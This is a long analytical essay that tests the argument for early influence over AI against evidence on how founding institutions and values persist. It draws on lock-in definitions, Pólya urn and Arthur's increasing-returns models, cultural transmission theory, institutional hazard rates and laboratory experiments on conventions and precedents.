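# How long founding institutions and values last, and what that implies for early influence over AI

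## The early-leverage argument and what history would have to show

Proponents of the early-leverage argument hold that the choices people make near the start of advanced AI's development will shape how sentient beings fare for a very long time, and that the same choices would matter much less if made later. These proponents include people who want to prevent suffering on an enormous scale, and some cite historical examples such as the United States Constitution. Economists, political scientists, psychologists and historians have all collected evidence on whether founding choices usually have such lasting effects.

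Researchers call this danger an s-risk, short for suffering risk. Althaus and Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) gave an early definition, describing s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts. "Significant" means large relative to expected future suffering, a reading that Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) also gives. Under this definition, the more suffering one expects in the future, the more suffering an event must cause to count. Max Daniel's definition, from his talk *S-risks* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017), is easier to apply because it uses a fixed comparison. He defines an s-risk as a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth so far.

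An s-risk need not involve extinction. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. This counts as an s-risk even though humanity survives and the future is still mostly happy. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* offers factory farming as its nearest precedent. The meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and by 2020 the figure was about 70 billion. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, concludes that technical capacity combined with moral indifference can produce a catastrophe. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours thinks fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on s-risks, and guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself.

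### The argument in five premises

Call the period in which AI systems come to do most of the work that decides economic and political outcomes the AI transition. The argument then runs:

1. AI will shape the treatment of very many sentient beings.
2. Some features of that treatment are undecided now.
3. Early choices will settle them.
4. The effects will last.
5. People can tell now which choices reduce suffering.

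It follows that an action near the start changes the long-run outcome more than the same action later, and that anyone who wants less suffering should act early.

Harris (2021), in *The Importance of Artificial Sentience*, made a case of this kind for the Sentience Institute, a research organisation that works to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings. He argued that artificial minds that can feel might one day number in the trillions or more (premise 1). Academics and policy-makers had a small but growing interest in them (premise 2), so people who acted immediately could influence future research, discussion and regulation, and would have "substantial leverage" (premise 3). His claim about duration was conditional. If the reader believes that humanity lives at a "hinge of history", because AI is about to develop rapidly or because something is about to fix society's values in place,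 then both the leverage and the urgency are much greater. Harris was cautious about premise 5 because nobody knew what advocates should demand or what attitudes the public held. He therefore recommended research and field-building among sympathetic specialists, and advised against mass outreach for the time being. High leverage also increases the damage a clumsy first campaign could do.

The early-leverage argument combines the claim that early advocates can steer a debate over the coming years or decades with a much larger claim, that their work may matter for the whole of the long-term future. Historical evidence can support the smaller claim fairly directly, but most of the argument's moral weight rests on the larger one.

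The larger claim also requires some event that fixes what comes after it, so that people who live before the event have influence that later people lack. Baumann explained why in his interview with Harris for the Sentience Institute, *Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering on moral circle expansion* (2021). A bigger future raises the stakes, but it also contains more agents who will shape the result, which dilutes our influence. He compared animal advocacy in Switzerland and the United States. The larger country has more at stake but also more people competing for influence, and on the face of it the two effects cancel. Baumann found an event that would change this plausible, but he was agnostic about how likely it was. He could not say whether 2021 was more pivotal than 1900, or even 1000.

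The conclusion needs all five premises, so doubts about each one add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming that the ones before it hold, should give the whole set about 33 percent. That figure is a little harsh on the argument, because a premise can be partly true. For example, an effect that lasts two centuries is worth having even if it does not last forever.

Historical evidence can help us judge whether early choices settle things, whether their effects last, and whether people at the time could see which choices would help. It is less useful for the premises about how many sentient beings AI will affect, which depends on future technology, and whether their treatment is still open, which is a question about the present.

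In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill compares society to molten glass, malleable now but liable to set. The Crooked Timber blog post *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) includes the historical pattern behind that image, "early plasticity, later rigidity", among the book's contentious claims. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill answers the objection that civilisation has always been in flux by comparing it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but still comes to rest in one slot. He expects AI to remove several causes of past change, including the deaths of rulers.

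If he is right, a record of rapid fading would not refute the argument. But anyone who sets that record aside because AI is different cannot treat the American founding as evidence that early choices last. MacAskill thinks it possible that the Founders made some of their values persist for an extremely long time, but history covers only the first 250 years. The rest is a forecast that the United States will win the race to superintelligence and build AI-enforced institutions on those values.

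### Persistence, path dependence, contingency and lock-in

Persistence is the continued presence, or measurable effect, of an early choice or event. A law's effects, for example, can persist after its repeal. A process is path dependent if different earlier steps could have led to a different outcome. Contingency is how easily an outcome could have gone another way.

An institution can last a long time even if its founders' choices made little difference. A port at the mouth of a great river may stand for a thousand years, but if one group of settlers had not built it, another would have. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) separates persistence from contingency. It defines the value of a state of affairs as its significance (average value per unit of time) multiplied by its persistence (how long it lasts). Contingency concerns how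 much of that value one can credit to a particular choice. Suppose a reform is worth 1 unit a year and lasts 200 years, for a total of 200 units. If other reformers would have won the same thing 20 years later, the first reformers can be credited with 20 units, a tenth of the total.

The philosopher Toby Ord used "lock-in" for a condition in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) avoid that wording because it requires deciding who has the ability to change what. It is unclear, for example, whether a regime is locked in if its ruler could change it but never will. They instead call a feature of the long-term future locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities still having a non-trivial probability.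 Human extinction counts as lock-in under this definition. They acknowledge that the definition does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to argument.

MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows but still finds the term awkward, because "notable" and "significant" have no sharp boundary and a locked-in society may keep changing a great deal along a course that an earlier event set. He prefers the term "persistent path dependence", which has three conditions. The effect must be path dependent, meaning it could easily have failed to occur. It must be extremely persistent, which he takes to mean lasting, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole lifetime. And it must predictably change the expected value of the future.

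### Four tests for a historical case

MacAskill's conditions translate into questions that one can put to a constitution, a creed or a technical standard, with one addition.

1. How long did the choice last?
2. Could it have gone otherwise?
3. Did it survive in the form its founders intended?
4. Was the effect foreseeable?

History is an imperfect test of the argument's claim about duration, because MacAskill has in mind a future that may last millions of years and no human institution is that old. Historians can still measure whether effects shrink over decades and centuries, and how fast.

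It also matters whether an organisation still serves its founders' intentions, because it can keep its name and founding text while its conduct changes completely. An advocate who founded it to reduce suffering would not count that as success. MacAskill himself says only that the Founders' values survived "in modified but recognisable form".

Foreseeability matters because even a large and lasting effect can't guide action if no one can predict it. Philosophers use the term cluelessness for the problem that an act's long-run consequences may be too uncertain for anyone to say whether it helps. DiGiovanni's answer relies on persistent states, conditions that the world can enter and then not leave for a very long time. If such states exist, an advocate only needs to make the relatively near-term prediction of which one the world will enter, and can ignore most of what follows. DiGiovanni adds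 that it might still be very hard to tell which persistent states are more prone to s-risks. Premise 5 assumes that we can tell.

Duration has a further complication, because a trait can persist in two senses. Take three invented provinces and the percentage of farms in each that cage their hens:

| Province | 1900 | 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 12 |
| B | 40 | 8 |
| C | 20 | 4 |

Relative persistence, in which places or groups keep their rank order on a trait, is perfect here. A still leads, C is still last, and the figures for 1900 predict those for 2000 exactly. Absolute persistence, in which the level itself stays the same, is poor, because caging has fallen by four-fifths everywhere. The gap between A and C has also shrunk, from 40 points to 8. A researcher could truthfully report strong persistence from these data and leave readers with the false impression that most of the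 caging was still going on. The level matters more than the ranking to anyone concerned with suffering, and if one AI regime covered the whole world, there would be no other places to rank it against.

### Deliberate influence and luck

Two years before his paper on artificial sentience, Harris asked in *How Tractable is Changing the Course of History?* (2019) how far a small group of thoughtful actors can push events in a direction they intend. He set this influence against three other sources of change: long-term trends; luck, such as rain on a particular day or traffic that makes someone miss a meeting; and deliberate decisions that outsiders can hardly affect, such as those a powerful politician reaches with a single adviser. Harris uses "contingency" for luck and hard-to-influence decisions together. This is narrower than the ordinary sense above, which also covers outcomes that advocates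 tipped, since those could easily have gone another way too.

The distinction matters for early leverage because luck shows that history could have gone differently without showing that anyone could have steered it. In A.J.P. Taylor's account of the assassination that preceded the First World War, five of the six conspirators in Sarajevo did nothing, and Gavrilo Princip got his shot at the Archduke only because the procession changed its route. Jones and Olken, economists whose work Harris reviews, offer a statistical version of the point in their study of economic growth around the deaths of national leaders. The variance in their growth estimates was 31 percent higher than in normal times, yet the average change was almost exactly zero. Leaders made a difference, but one could not predict from a leader's death whether growth would rise or fall.

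Among his other cases, Harris judged that the industrial revolution probably depended little on contingency. Some radical change in eighteenth-century France looked likely, given the state's debts and rigid institutions, though the Revolution could have gone differently at many points. The best example of one person's deliberate influence is Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which helped to start modern American environmentalism. Animal Charity Evaluators estimated that Carson plausibly brought pesticide regulation and the environmental movement forward by about one to ten years, and Harris thought ten years was too high. Counted as in the reform example, her contribution is those few years, however long the movement lasts.

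Harris concluded that small groups can significantly influence the course of history, though luck and slow trends limit them. It is doubtful that the evidence firmly supports this, because he relied on summaries and literature reviews, and he noted that historians of the war rarely ask outright whether it would have happened without a given person or event. Sentience Institute's *SI Staff Questions (pre and post report) for key issues in history* lists its staff's opinions before and after the project. On a scale from 0 (key actors have no control) to 10 (one small group could determine an entire major event), Harris moved from 4 to 3, while his editor, Jacy Reese, moved from 4 to 5. They worked through the same cases and changed their minds in opposite directions, which is a good reason to want quantitative evidence.

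### Survivors, and the kinds of evidence

Counting how long institutions have lasted can introduce survivorship bias, the error of judging durability from the cases that lasted because those that vanished are out of sight. Suppose that of 100 institutions founded in the same year, 90 fail within two decades and 10 are still running after two centuries. A historian who looks only at those 10 may conclude that institutions of this kind endure, but a founder starting today faces the odds of the original 100. Citing the American Constitution as evidence of durability raises the same problem, because people choose it as an example because it survived.

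The bias can affect careful work too. The sociologist William Gamson studied 53 American groups that challenged the status quo between 1800 and 1945, and found that 26 won new advantages for the people they represented, while 22 collapsed without winning any. But as Harris pointed out, a group had to reach a certain prominence before anyone could study it, so the true success rate is probably lower.

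The remedy for survivorship bias is to follow every member of a class from its founding, including the failures. Researchers can do this for national constitutions, and to some extent for companies and technical standards. These records are good evidence of how long institutions last, but not of whether they caused anything. To study causes, economists look for historical accidents that exposed some places to a possible cause but not others, and compare similar places in the two groups. Researchers also compare regions to trace old differences in values, and studies of migrants' descendants help to show whether those values travel with people or stay with places. In laboratory experiments, researchers can run the same beginning many times and see how often it ends differently, although the experiments last hours rather than centuries. Formal models specify the conditions under which an early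 advantage should last or fade. Case histories provide the weakest evidence about causes and are the most exposed to survivorship bias, but they are often the only source on what the founders intended and what they expected to happen.

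## Theory: why early choices last or fade

The Pólya urn is a simple model in which early choices matter most. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, so every red draw makes the next red draw more likely. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson uses the urn to explain path dependence. He points out that the mix could settle anywhere between nearly all red and nearly all blue, so 100 runs would probably give 100 different endings. Within any one run, though, the mix soon steadies, because each new ball is a smaller part of the total.

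### What an early choice is worth

Now suppose an advocate who wants red chooses the colour of one added ball, and the rest are left to chance. If the urn holds N balls and R of them are red, the expected final share of red is its present share, R/N. (The next ball is red with probability R/N, so the expected share after the next draw is (R + R/N)/(N + 1), which equals R/N.) Adding a red ball makes the share (R + 1)/(N + 1), and adding a blue one makes it R/(N + 1), so choosing red over blue raises the expected final share by 1/(N + 1).

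At the first draw the urn holds 2 balls, so choosing red instead of the other colour raises the expected share of red by 1/3, from 1/3 to 2/3. At the hundred-and-first draw the urn holds 102 balls, and the same choice raises the expected share by 1/103, just under one percentage point. An advocate who arrived then would have to choose the colour of 51 balls in a row to have the same effect as one choice at the start.

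Even so, the first pick guarantees little. If the first added ball is red, red still ends up in the minority in a quarter of runs. A pick's influence also depends on how many balls are already in the urn, not on the calendar date. In an urn that starts with 50 balls of each colour, the first added ball is only 1 of 101 balls. Anyone who says that AI governance is still at the first draw has to count existing laws and companies as balls already in the urn.

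The economist Brian Arthur studied a similar process in markets with increasing returns, where an option becomes more rewarding as more people adopt it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur 1989) showed that random early events in such markets can commit an economy to one technology, which may not be the better one and which ordinary taxes or subsidies will not easily dislodge. Arthur's working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) sets out the model step by step, and it differs slightly from an urn model. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but every buyer also gains from the number of people who have already made the same choice.

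Suppose a lead of ten adopters is just enough to outweigh a buyer's own taste. While the lead is smaller, buyers follow their taste, and the lead goes up or down by one at random with each purchase. Once A is ten ahead, even buyers who prefer B choose A, so the lead grows with every purchase and nobody buys B again.

In Arthur's model, an early purchase has no more influence than a later one, provided neither side has yet reached a lead of ten. By the standard arithmetic of random walks, A's chance of winning is its lead plus ten, divided by twenty, which gives 50 percent at the start and 75 percent when A is five ahead. Deciding whether a purchase goes to A or its rival therefore changes that chance by 10 percentage points, whether it is the first purchase or the eightieth. Once either side leads by ten, the outcome is fixed and later purchases have no effect on it. The race lasts 100 purchases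 on average. The only risk for an advocate who waits is that the race ends first, whereas in the urn an advocate's influence shrinks with every draw.

Both results depend on how the next adopter responds to a lead. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) reviews a more general urn, in which the chance of adding a colour can be any function of its current share. *Large Deviations Theory of Increasing Returns* (2022) applies this to customers who ask a few earlier customers what they bought and choose the most common answer. If each customer asks three people, a product with 60 percent of the market attracts the next customer about 65 percent of the time. Because the leading product attracts more than its current share of new customers, leads grow until one firm almost surely has the whole market. But if more than one customer in six does the opposite of what the sample suggests, a little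 algebra shows that leads shrink and the market drifts back to an even split from any start.

Diminishing returns also erase early leads. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as it spreads because good dam sites become scarce. Buyers then turn to whichever option is less used, and the order in which buyers arrived stops mattering.

A single history cannot refute the urn model, because any ending is compatible with it. Refuting it takes many histories with comparable starts. If they all finish near the same mix, or if leaders keep losing their lead late on, the early draws did not decide the outcome. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, adds that the next outcome can depend on the past even when the long-run outcome does not. If every ball drawn goes back with one of the opposite colour, earlier draws change the odds of the next one, but every urn still ends up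 half red. Page's historical example is the American move west. Earlier migration affected which region filled up first, but people would eventually have moved from Ohio to California even without the gold strike. Evidence that an early event changed the next 20 years therefore does not show that it changed the long-run outcome.

### Exit, newcomers and changing returns

The urn and Arthur's model share three assumptions: nobody leaves an option after adopting it, no new option appears, and the returns to adoption keep following the same rule.

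Going first has no special value when old members leave as new ones join. Suppose a random ball leaves the urn whenever a new one comes in, so the urn stays at 100 balls. One colour will still take over eventually, but until it does, choosing the colour of a new ball shifts that colour's chance of taking over by 1/100, whether in year 1 or year 1,000. The first chooser had an advantage only because the urn was small. People also die and are replaced, so advocates of a value in a community of constant size gain no extra leverage from being early, unless one side is about to win outright.

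A newcomer can make the original contest irrelevant. In the plain urn, if a single green ball is added to 102 others, green balls will on average make up just under 1 percent of the final total, but the plain urn leaves out differences in quality. In Arthur's model, a new technology wins if its advantage is worth more than the incumbent's head start. If each existing user adds one unit of value, a rival must be more than 1,000 units better to beat an incumbent with 1,000 users.

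Arthur himself notes that if the gains from experience run out, both technologies can end up sharing the market. A change in circumstances can also leave people stuck with a technology that no longer suits them. Arthur's examples are the narrow gauge of British railways, which engineers had adopted for sound reasons, and the QWERTY typewriter keyboard, a case that other economists dispute.

### Coordination and vested interests

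Pierson argues that political institutions are at least as prone to increasing returns as technologies are, partly because people need to coordinate. Arthur imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers don't care which side of the road they use, as long as everyone uses the same one. Once most drivers keep left, no driver gains by switching alone. This is a coordination equilibrium, and it can last without anyone defending it. People also learn skills that suit the rules they live under, and they expect others to keep obeying those rules. Replacing the rules means repeating the work of setting them up.

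An arrangement can also last because people with a vested interest in it defend it. Pierson notes that a group with authority over others can use it to change the rules in its own favour, so a small early difference in power may widen over time.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that avoidable mistakes of this kind should be rare in markets, because investors who foresee a better path can profit by backing it. Pierson replies that this hardly applies to politics, because nobody can patent a constitution, voters cannot see from a price that an institution is failing, and most political decision rules favour the status quo. He argues convincingly that political institutions are hard to change, but his argument does not establish how long they last.

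Pierson takes the political scientist Theda Skocpol's data on American voluntary associations as strong evidence of persistence. Skocpol tracked associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1 percent of the population (or half that, for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least five decades, and 10 were still above it when Pierson wrote. But survivorship bias affects these figures, and three-quarters of even these large associations had fallen below the threshold by then.

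A founder's rules can also stay in force without achieving anything. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) distinguish the power that formal rules confer (de jure) from the power that people get by other means (de facto). The discussion-paper version models a conflict between landowners and workers over whether employers must compete for labour or may coerce it. Democracy takes de jure power from the landowners, who can respond by spending more on lobbying or paramilitary forces.

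Suppose landowners need 100 units of influence to get their way, and the old franchise gives them 60, so they buy the other 40. If a new franchise gives them only 10, they buy 90, provided that cheap labour is worth more to them than the influence costs. The workers' position is then the same as before, even though the constitution has changed. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance, and illustrate their ideas with the American South, Latin America and Liberia. But if democracy limits what the elite can do with de facto power, such as the influence they buy, the model switches between democracy and nondemocracy over time, and economic policy changes with the regime.

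Researchers can test this account by looking at what elites do after a reform. If policy stays the same even though the elite spends no more on lobbying or force than before, the model's explanation is wrong. The coordination account instead predicts that a convention that benefits nobody should collapse quickly once people trust that everyone else will switch. The first model poses a problem for advocates of animals and artificial minds, because neither group can lobby to keep protections that others wrote for them.

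### Parents, surroundings and copying

Values last only if each generation picks them up. In *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, Bisin and Verdier (2001) assume that parents want their children to share their preferences because they judge their children's futures by their own tastes, which the paper calls "imperfect empathy". A parent passes on a trait with some probability. If the parent fails, the child copies a random member of society.

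Let q be the share of people who hold the trait, d₁ the success rate of parents who hold it, and d₂ the success rate of parents who do not. The next generation's share is then q + q(1 − q)(d₁ − d₂). If 20 percent of people hold the trait and the success rates are 50 and 30 percent, the share rises to 23.2 percent.

Minority parents have more reason than majority parents to work at passing on their trait, since a child who learns from the surrounding population will probably pick up the majority's. If each group's success rate in passing on its trait falls in proportion as the trait spreads, the population settles at a mix that depends only on how much each group minds losing its children to the other. If holders of one trait mind three times as much as the other group, their trait ends up at 75 percent, whether it started at 5 percent or 95. The model explains why minority cultures survive,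 but it also predicts that a founder who doubles a trait's initial share has no permanent effect on how common it is.

The prediction reverses if parents pass on their trait more successfully when it is common, for instance because a large community can run its own schools. The starting share then decides which trait takes over. Researchers can distinguish the two versions by surveying whether minority parents make more effort to pass on their trait. It would also be evidence against a stable mix if societies with similar parents but different starting shares never converged.

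Whether it is better to copy one's elders depends on how often conditions change. The anthropology paper *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers 1988) models a population in which some people work out for themselves how to behave and others copy. Suppose the right behaviour brings a benefit of 10, the wrong one brings nothing, and working it out uses up 3 of that benefit, leaving 7. Someone who copies a parent who worked it out gets the full 10 if conditions have stayed the same since. If conditions change in one generation out of 20, copying brings 9.5 on average. If they change every other generation, it brings 5, less than the 7 from working it out.

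Copying also becomes less useful as it spreads, because more people copy other copiers. Even if the environment changes only once in 20 generations, behaviour copied seven times without a check is worth slightly less than learning afresh (10 × 0.95⁷ is 6.98). Copiers multiply until their advantage is gone, and Kameda and Nakanishi's *Does social/cultural learning increase human adaptability?* explains that the population then does exactly as well as one with no copiers. *The evolution of social learning*, a tutorial that rebuilds the model, shows that the average does rise if individuals copy first and work things out for themselves only if the copied behaviour fails.

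Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed much of the wider theory. Boyd and Richerson (1996) describe young rats that acquire a taste for a food after smelling it on other rats' fur, which helps them only while that food remains available and safe. *The Pleistocene and the Origins of Human Culture* argues that the basic function of social learning is to cope with environments that vary. Instinct would be enough in an environment that never changed. Copying helps when the environment is stable in the sense that it changes slowly enough for the elders' knowledge to remain useful.

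On this theory, traditions should fade faster in populations whose ancestors lived through unstable conditions. The economists Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn have tested this prediction with climate records. The theory fits practical skills better than moral views. A farmer finds out at harvest that the old planting date no longer works, but someone who has inherited a mistaken moral view about animals gets no similar feedback. Such views may outlive the conditions that produced them.

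### Retention, hazard and half-life

Suppose two groups in one society differ on some trait, and a fraction r of the gap survives each generation. After n generations, rⁿ of the gap is left. In the model of parents and surroundings, if parents pass on the trait half the time and all the other children copy from society at large, r is 0.5, and about a millionth of the gap remains after 20 generations. If those other children take four-fifths of their influences from within their own group, r rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.9. Separate schools and neighbourhoods can therefore matter as much as parents.

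| Retained per generation | Left after 20 generations (about 500 years) | Half-life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | about 1% | about 80 years |
| 0.90 | about 12% | about 160 years |
| 0.99 | about 82% | about 1,700 years |

A small survey of parents and children could easily fail to distinguish a retention rate of 0.80 per generation from one of 0.90, yet after 500 years the remaining effects would differ tenfold. For half of an effect to last a million years, each generation would have to lose less than 2 parts in 100,000. The assumption of constant retention can be tested, because it implies that the gap should shrink by the same proportion every generation. If the gap shrinks quickly and then holds steady for centuries, something other than simple inheritance is sustaining it.

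Institutions often end outright instead of shrinking, so a useful measure for them is the hazard, the probability that an institution that still exists will end in the next unit of time. If the hazard is a constant h per year, the share that survives for t years is e^(−ht). Half have ended after ln 2 / h years (about 0.693 / h), which is the half-life. A hazard of 2 percent a year gives a half-life of about 35 years.

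If the hazard falls with age, that formula understates how long the survivors will last. For example, if institutions face a hazard of 2 percent a year for their first 20 years and 0.5 percent after that, the half-life of the whole class is about 79 years, but an institution that survives the first 20 years has even odds of lasting another 139.

The average hazard can fall, though, even if no institution grows stronger. If half the institutions in a class face a hazard of 10 percent a year and half face 1 percent, the average starts at 5.5 percent and drops to about 1.6 percent after 30 years. It drops because most of the frail institutions have gone. Pierson's claim that leaving an arrangement gets harder with time predicts that institutions of the same kind become safer as they age, so a flat or rising hazard among them would count against it.

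A falling hazard, or yearly chance of ending, leads to lock-in only if it falls fast enough. If an institution's hazard is 1 divided by its age, one that reaches 100 has even odds of reaching 200, and one that reaches 200 has even odds of reaching 400, but all of them end eventually. If the hazard instead starts at 2 percent and halves every 20 years, about 56 percent of institutions never end. The larger claim about AI and the long-term future requires this second kind of decline. Two centuries of records could be enough to distinguish the two, but a hazard that has fallen for 200 years may still level off later.

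## Laboratory experiments on conventions and precedents

Most laboratory experiments on conventions give people a trivial task, such as guessing a distance or picking a number, and track what happens to the group's first answer.

### Planted norms

Jacobs and Campbell (1961) used an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. People can't check their estimates of the movement, so they rely on each other's. Control groups settled at about 4 inches. In the experimental groups, up to three confederates (people secretly working for the researchers) announced 15 or 16 inches. The researchers then replaced one member at a time, counting each replacement as a new generation. The exaggeration lasted several generations after the last confederate left, but it shrank quickly because each newcomer guessed a little lower than the people they had learned from. Starting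 with more confederates made little clear difference.

MacNeil and Sherif (1976), in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, suspected that the planted figure had been too far-fetched and too narrow to catch on. They put teenage boys in a larger room in groups of four, with three confederates in each starting group. They planted either a moderate norm (9 to 15 inches) or an extreme one (15 to 21 inches). The table shows the average estimate and the share of estimates still inside the planted range, starting with the first group that had no confederates left.

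| Generation | Moderate norm | Extreme norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11.2 inches, 91% in range | 15.9 inches, 63% in range |
| 4 | 9.9 inches, 72% in range | 8.2 inches, 5% in range |
| 8 | 7.3 inches, 27% in range | 6.5 inches, 2% in range |

In the fourth generation, most estimates in the moderate groups still followed the planted norm, even though nobody in those groups had ever met a confederate, assuming the longest-serving member left each time. By the eighth generation, the groups that had started with confederates no longer differed significantly from groups that had never had one.

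The groups without a planted norm averaged about 4.75 inches over their eight generations. The moderate norm kept about 88 percent of its distance from that average in each generation, a half-life of about five generations. The extreme norm kept about 77 percent, a half-life of under three. These rates are rough because each condition had only two groups, and a laboratory generation lasts only as long as four people take to make 30 guesses each. The difference between the two norms is more informative than the rates themselves, because the further a planted norm was from what people would have settled on anyway, the faster it faded.

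The unplanted norm barely changed, but its persistence had little to do with its founders and was not path dependent, because any new group would have arrived at much the same figure.

A founder's choice is more likely to last when the alternatives are no better. MacNeil and Sherif describe an experiment by Weick and Gilfillan (1971) in which three men each named a number from 0 to 10, without conferring, and tried to make the numbers add up to a target. At least 25 procedures would work. The researchers assigned each group one of them and replaced the group's members over 11 generations. Groups that started with a complicated procedure had moved to an easier one by the fourth generation, while groups that started with an easy procedure kept it to the end, even though others were just as easy. Most founders get less help than the researchers provided by teaching each newcomer the group's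 procedure.

### Precedents in coordination games

Groups can also get stuck with an early choice that every member would like to abandon. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had people choose an effort level from 1 to 7, usually for ten rounds, without talking to each other. In *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, Crawford (1997) describes their designs and tries to explain why the results differed so much.

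*Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1991) reports games in which nine people each chose a number every round. In the main version, a higher group median raised everyone's earnings, but players lost money for choosing a number away from the median. Each player earned $1.30 a round if all nine chose 7, and $1.00 if all nine chose 4. A player who moved alone from 4 to 7 would earn only 55 cents and leave the median unchanged. In every group, the first round's median became the final outcome. That median varied between groups and was usually below 7.

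In their 1990 games, groups had 14 to 16 players, and everyone's earnings depended on the lowest effort in the group. Each player would again have earned $1.30 if all had chosen 7, but if even one player chose 1, anyone who chose 7 earned 10 cents. In the first round, 31 percent of players chose 7 and only 2 percent chose 1. The groups still drifted down towards 1, and Crawford finds no sign that their starting points affected where they ended.

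Changing how people enter the game can also prevent a bad outcome. In 1993 the same researchers auctioned the nine places in the median game among 18 people before each round. All eight groups reached effort level 7 within three to five rounds, whereas all six groups that played without an auction had ended below it. By paying a high price for a place, a player shows that they expect the others to choose 7 too.

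The first round may predict the last without causing it. Cautious people, for example, will choose low effort at the start and keep choosing it for the same reason. Al-Ubaydli (2009), in *How large looms the ghost of the past?*, tested this by setting the precedent at random. Seven players chose between a safe option and a risky one that paid more if most of the group also chose it. After two rounds, groups of three played a final round on their own. In some sessions, four of the seven players were computers that always chose as a bloc, so chance decided which precedent the three humans took into the final round.

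When all the players were human, all twelve small groups, six with a good precedent and six with a bad one, still followed it in the last round. When chance set the precedent, all nine groups with a good one kept it, but only three of the ten with a bad one did. The measured effect of precedent was therefore 30 percentage points instead of 100, and with so few groups it was only weakly significant.

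Al-Ubaydli also found that people who chose the safe option were more averse to risk on average, which fits the idea that cautious groups create their own bad precedents. Caution may not explain the whole difference, though. Players knew that chance had set the computers' choices, so they couldn't learn anything about each other from a bad start. Real precedents work partly by giving people that information, since a bad start among humans is evidence that the others are cautious. The experiment is still a reason to be careful with historical comparisons, because a population that cooperates well may be more likely both to adopt good institutions and to keep them.

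Schotter and Sopher (2003) studied advice that players passed to the next generation. As Al-Ubaydli notes, all the equilibria in their game were efficient, so no group could settle into one that was worse for everybody. Their experiment therefore could not show whether good advice can help a group recover from a bad start.

### Replayed markets

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) came closest to rerunning history in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They offered 48 unknown songs to 14,341 people over two experiments. Some participants chose without seeing anyone else's choices, which gave a measure of each song's quality. The rest each joined one of eight separate "worlds", where all download counts started at zero and participants could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

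The eight worlds produced different charts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In the second experiment, which listed songs in order of popularity, success became more unequal and less predictable. Market research could not have removed this uncertainty, since the songs and starting points were identical and the audiences were comparable. The result is good evidence of contingency, but it also suggests that it is hard to foresee which early choices will matter.

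Salganik and colleagues did not manipulate early downloads in their original experiment. In a follow-up study, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the true popularity ranking. Among 12,207 participants, the false ranking became self-fulfilling for most songs, though not for the market as a whole. Deliberate intervention can therefore have a lasting effect within such a market, even if it can't reverse the whole ranking.

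Hossain and Morgan (2009) tested whether a market would get stuck on an inferior product, as some economists believe happened with the QWERTY keyboard. Groups of four chose between two platforms over 15 rounds, and in most cases only the inferior one was available for the first five. According to HKUST (2010), Hossain's university, the better platform won even when it cost more, reaching 90 percent of the market within four rounds. None of sixty contests ended with players stuck on the inferior platform, according to the researchers' own tally, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). They concluded that the danger of lock-in lies "more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace".

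That conclusion is too strong. The blogger Tom Bozzo (2009) objected that the game lacks the increasing returns that the economist Paul David had in mind when he wrote about QWERTY. Earnings in Hossain and Morgan's game depend only on who uses a platform in the current round, whereas in Arthur's model they depend on past adoptions. Five rounds of monopoly therefore give the inferior platform no accumulated advantage.

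The result is also fragile. In *Platform selection in the lab*, Heggedal and Helland (2014) reproduced the original finding with 108 students, then changed one payoff in each version of the game. In one version, a player on the inferior platform with both trading partners and no competitor now earned 19 points after fees instead of 8. Each player still earned 9 if everyone used the better platform, and no one could gain by being the only player to leave it. The better platform's share stayed below 30 percent in the last ten rounds, compared with over 80 percent under the original payoffs, although standard theory implies that the change should not matter.

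Heggedal and Helland's explanation is that people return to choices that have paid well before, even if those payoffs cannot last once others respond. They also found that people were less likely to coordinate on the better platform if the inferior one had started with a monopoly. Early leads can therefore matter in these markets, but how much depends on small details of the payoffs.

### Overturning a convention

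People who arrive late can still organise against an established convention. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues let ten groups of about 20 people settle on a convention, then had confederates push for a different one, varying the confederates' share of the group. Their article for Atlas of Science, *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, explains that classical stability analysis would require 51 percent of a group to start the change. The tipping point in their experiment was about 25 percent, and minorities that reached it consistently overturned the convention.

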